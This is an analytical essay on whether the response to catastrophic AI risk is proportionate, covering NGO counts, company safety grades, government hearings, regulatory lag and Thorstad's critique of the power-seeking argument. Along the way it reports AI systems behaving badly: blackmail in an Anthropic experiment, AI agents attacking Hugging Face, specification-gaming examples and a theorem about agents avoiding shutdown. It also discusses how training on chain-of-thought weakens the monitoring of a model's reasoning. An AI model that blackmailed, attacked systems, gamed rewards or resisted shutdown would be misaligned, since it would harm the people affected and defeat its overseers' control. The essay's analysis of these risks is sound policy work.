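Comparing the response to AI risk with the response to another danger does not require guessing probabilities. The UN had admitted 3,907 non-governmental organisations as observers to its climate process by its November 2025 conference. Segerie compares this with about 45 non-technical organisations in AI safety, a ratio of about 87 to one.

The two numbers come from very different kinds of list. A university or trade association can be a climate observer even if climate is a small part of its work and it sends two people to a conference once a year. McAleese's 45 are mostly organizations with full-time staff working on AI safety. A closer match for the observers would be everyone who wrote to the UN about AI. The Global Dialogue received 1,534 submissions, some from governments, which brings the ratio down to about 2.5 to one. Most of those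 were not about catastrophe, and counting only the 108 that a language model flagged for loss of control gives 36 to one. The AI field is smaller by every measure, but the size of the gap depends almost entirely on who is included.

The environmental movement has also had longer to grow. Segerie notes that it is over fifty years old, while most of the AI organisations are under five. It is reasonable to date climate change as a political issue from 1988, when the scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that warming had begun and the UN set up its scientific panel on the subject. The equivalent year for catastrophic AI risk is 2023. In 1991, three years after Hansen's testimony, governments had only started to negotiate a climate treaty. They agreed on one in 1992, and there was no conference under it to observe until 1995. The Climate Action Network began in 1989 with about 60 member organisations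 and now has more than 2,500.

At the same age, the AI field doesn't look unusually small, and some governments have moved faster. The EU and California had binding rules on frontier AI within three years. The starting dates can be disputed, since scientists warned an American president about carbon dioxide in 1965 and a few people were writing about superintelligence long before 2023. But moving both dates back would not bring back a ratio of 87 to one.

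Even with a perfect count, the response to another risk may be a poor target for AI safety. Global emissions kept rising through three decades of conferences with thousands of observers. The campaign against nuclear weapons that Segerie admires won a treaty, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined it. If AI safety had 3,907 organisations, we would know that many people cared, but we would still know very little about whether they were safer.

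### Are people using the measures they already have?

A more practical test is whether companies and governments have done the things that most specialists agree would help. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check orders for parts of dangerous viruses. Many do so voluntarily, but a customer refused by one company can try another that doesn't check, so the case for a legal requirement is strong. Screening costs relatively little and would also help against bioterrorists who don't use AI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned it, but Segerie wrote in summer 2026 that no country had made it compulsory.

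He also quotes Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research. Shlegeris once thought that dealing with misaligned AI would take brilliant new insights. He now thinks that about 40 fairly easy measures would remove much of the problem, but that companies lack the time or appetite to carry them out. One basic failure is training a model to make its step-by-step reasoning look good, which Anthropic has acknowledged doing by accident more than once. Reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers is one of the better ways to catch it planning something bad, but only if developers never train the model in this way.

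Several groups grade companies on such practices. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates risk management, gave its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that combined the best practices of all its competitors would have scored 59%. Segerie still cites these ratings, but *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) is newer. It scored the documents in which twelve developers explain how they will manage catastrophic risk. The median developer scored about 18% and could have tripled that to 54% by copying its competitors' best practices.

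In the most recent grades, from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), Anthropic came first of nine companies with a C+ overall. For "existential safety", meaning preparation for the most extreme risks, the best grade was a D+ and six companies failed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the reviewers' finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds.

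The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so its grades are unlikely to be generous. More generally, these grades mostly measure what companies write down and disclose. A company could score 100% and still have a dangerous model, or get no credit for careful work that it never publishes. The measures themselves may also be insufficient. A commenter on Segerie's post doubted that current best practice would achieve much, and Segerie agrees that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe. He replies that outside testing and incident reports would show whether the easy measures are enough. This seems to me only a partial answer to critics of regulation, who can say that unproven measures can do harm too. That objection is much harder to make against DNA screening, which is cheap and useful whatever one thinks of AI.

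### Have the responsible bodies examined the claim?

Segerie and Thorstad will not agree on the size of the risk, but they could agree on how a government should handle the question. A body with the power to act should hear the case for worrying and the best case against it, reach a conclusion, publish its reasons and say what would make it reconsider. A parliament that did all this would meet the standard even if it decided to do nothing, but one that passed a strict law in a panic would not.

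California has come closest to a proper hearing of the claim that frontier AI is dangerous. Governor Newsom gave reasons for vetoing SB 1047, appointed experts to study the subject, received their report and signed a different law. The US Senate heard from both sides at its 2023 forum on "doomsday scenarios", but the road map that followed only noted that participants disagreed. President Trump called the danger a hoax without publishing his reasons. But a month later, his new Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting and commissioned a report on the risks from AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of the models themselves, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). If the group publishes that report and explains how it judges the evidence, the federal government will have given the claim a proper hearing, whatever it decides.

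International bodies have responded less consistently. Segerie reports that the G7's 2026 ministerial declaration covered cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction but left out loss of control. Outsiders can't tell whether an omission like that followed a careful discussion or no discussion at all.

A fair hearing also depends on who testifies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 102 witnesses on AI in 2025, up from five in 2017. Industry's share rose from 13% to 37%, making it the largest group, while academia's fell to 15%. Company witnesses often know the most about frontier models, and some have warned legislators frankly, as Jack Clark did in June 2025, but they also have the most to lose from strict rules.

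A government can reason carefully and still make a mistake that kills as many people as a careless one would. It can also commission reports for years to avoid a decision. Due consideration is therefore a minimum standard for judging governments. A response that falls short of it is hard to defend, but meeting the standard does not by itself protect people.

### Do the rules keep pace?

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. On November 20, 2026, it reported that this "time horizon" was doubling about every 3.6 months on its mainly software tasks. It had been about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. At that rate, the effect of a delay is simple to calculate:

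growth in time horizon = 2^(months of delay ÷ 3.6)

A one-year delay, such as the one between the start of the EU's duties for developers and their enforcement, means roughly a tenfold increase. New York's RAISE Act takes effect 19 months after the legislature passed it, and the formula gives a nearly fortyfold increase over that time. The true figure may be lower because the pace has not been constant.

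These calculations show how quickly a law can become outdated, but a time horizon on software tasks doesn't measure danger. A law also doesn't have to change each time a model improves. California's disclosure rules apply whether a model's time horizon is an hour or a month. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is more likely to become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount of computing.

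Rules should be in force before the danger they are meant to prevent, and by that test the record is mixed. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a few weeks before the Commission could have fined anyone. But the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models the month before, without needing a new law. Officials can act within days if they already have the powers, so a legislature that can't keep up with the technology could grant broad powers in advance. Dean Ball's worry about locking in mistakes applies here, because broad powers are also the easiest to misuse.

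The comparison with climate change also fails because global warming grew slowly, which gave campaigners decades to build their organisations. The AI risk field may be the right size for its age and still be too small if it has only a few years to grow.

### Has policy run ahead of the argument?

So far the question has been whether the response is large enough. Thorstad instead breaks down the argument from power-seeking to assess whether the case for the risk is strong enough to justify the existing response.

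The argument rests on instrumental convergence, which Thorstad separates into three claims that people tend to conflate. The first, which he accepts, is that power would help many kinds of agent achieve their goals. The second is that many kinds of agent would therefore pursue power, which is less certain because agents usually care about several things. The argument needs the third and strongest claim, that they would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, but he finds no good support for it.

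Some defenders point to AI systems that learned the wrong goal. A program rewarded for leaving few tomatoes visibly dry put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see them. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that language models are much better at understanding what people mean. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

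Other defenders rely on a 2021 proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues that, for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, an agent does better by keeping its options open. Being shut down closes off every option, so most such agents would avoid it. Thorstad responds by imagining that designers replace the "off" state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent can only count sheep in many different ways. The theorem would then imply that most agents would go there and stay. If that seems silly, he argues, then counting possible rewards is a poor guide to what a trained system will want. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the road, but it isn't luck that most people who meet her don't attack her.

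This is a good objection to treating the theorem as a proof of catastrophe. The reply about language models is weaker, because a model can explain why something is wrong and then do it. The blackmail in Anthropic's experiment and the attack on Hugging Face were far less serious than the permanent disempowerment of humanity, but both are evidence against the idea that moral understanding determines how a system will behave.

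The less the present level of concern costs, the weaker the argument needed to justify it. Jones's model would justify large spending at a risk of 1%, so a government need not be convinced by the power-seeking argument, as long as it finds the argument plausible enough to put the risk above a fraction of a percent. Thorstad could fairly answer that a failed argument doesn't justify even that estimate, and that money spent on speculative threats can't be spent on poverty or disease. But his criticism doesn't address misuse. SB 1047, one of his three examples of excessive concern, was partly about people using AI to cause mass casualties, and it never became law.

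### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Many critics think attention to extinction does damage even if the risk is real. They include the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, Thorstad, and a 2023 editorial in *Nature*. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the argument formally in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. According to this argument, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves, turns public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. These effects would distract from the harm that AI causes now.

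Swoboda and colleagues accept that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they consider ChatGPT a simpler explanation for both this growth and the concern about AI. They add that more investment could pay for work on both present and future problems, and that many of the people who signed the 2023 statement had no company to promote. One of the authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the answer, though readers can check the reasoning.

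In September 2026, Ahmed (2026) made a sharper version of the complaint in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, arguing that AI firms were using unproven warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. Some firms may well want such restrictions. That would be a reason to write rules that don't favour large companies, but it has no bearing on whether the warnings are true.

Most of the direct evidence is against the claim that warnings about extinction distract people from immediate harms. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, people who read about existential risk became no less worried about immediate harms. Bruinsma and colleagues found that Swedish opinion pages put more emphasis on short-term risks from 2022 onwards, when warnings of extinction became famous. Their study covered only 74 articles in one small country, though, and the emphasis might have grown even more without the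 warnings. Segerie says the G7 put child safety first among AI risks in 2026, which we would hardly expect if extinction had taken over the agenda.

None of this evidence covers areas where attention is scarce, such as research budgets and committee time. Safety papers overtook ethics papers in Silva's count, but the total was growing fast, so the amount of work on ethics may not have shrunk even though its share did. Showing that safety work displaced ethics work would require evidence that donors and reviewers rejected ethics projects to make room for it.
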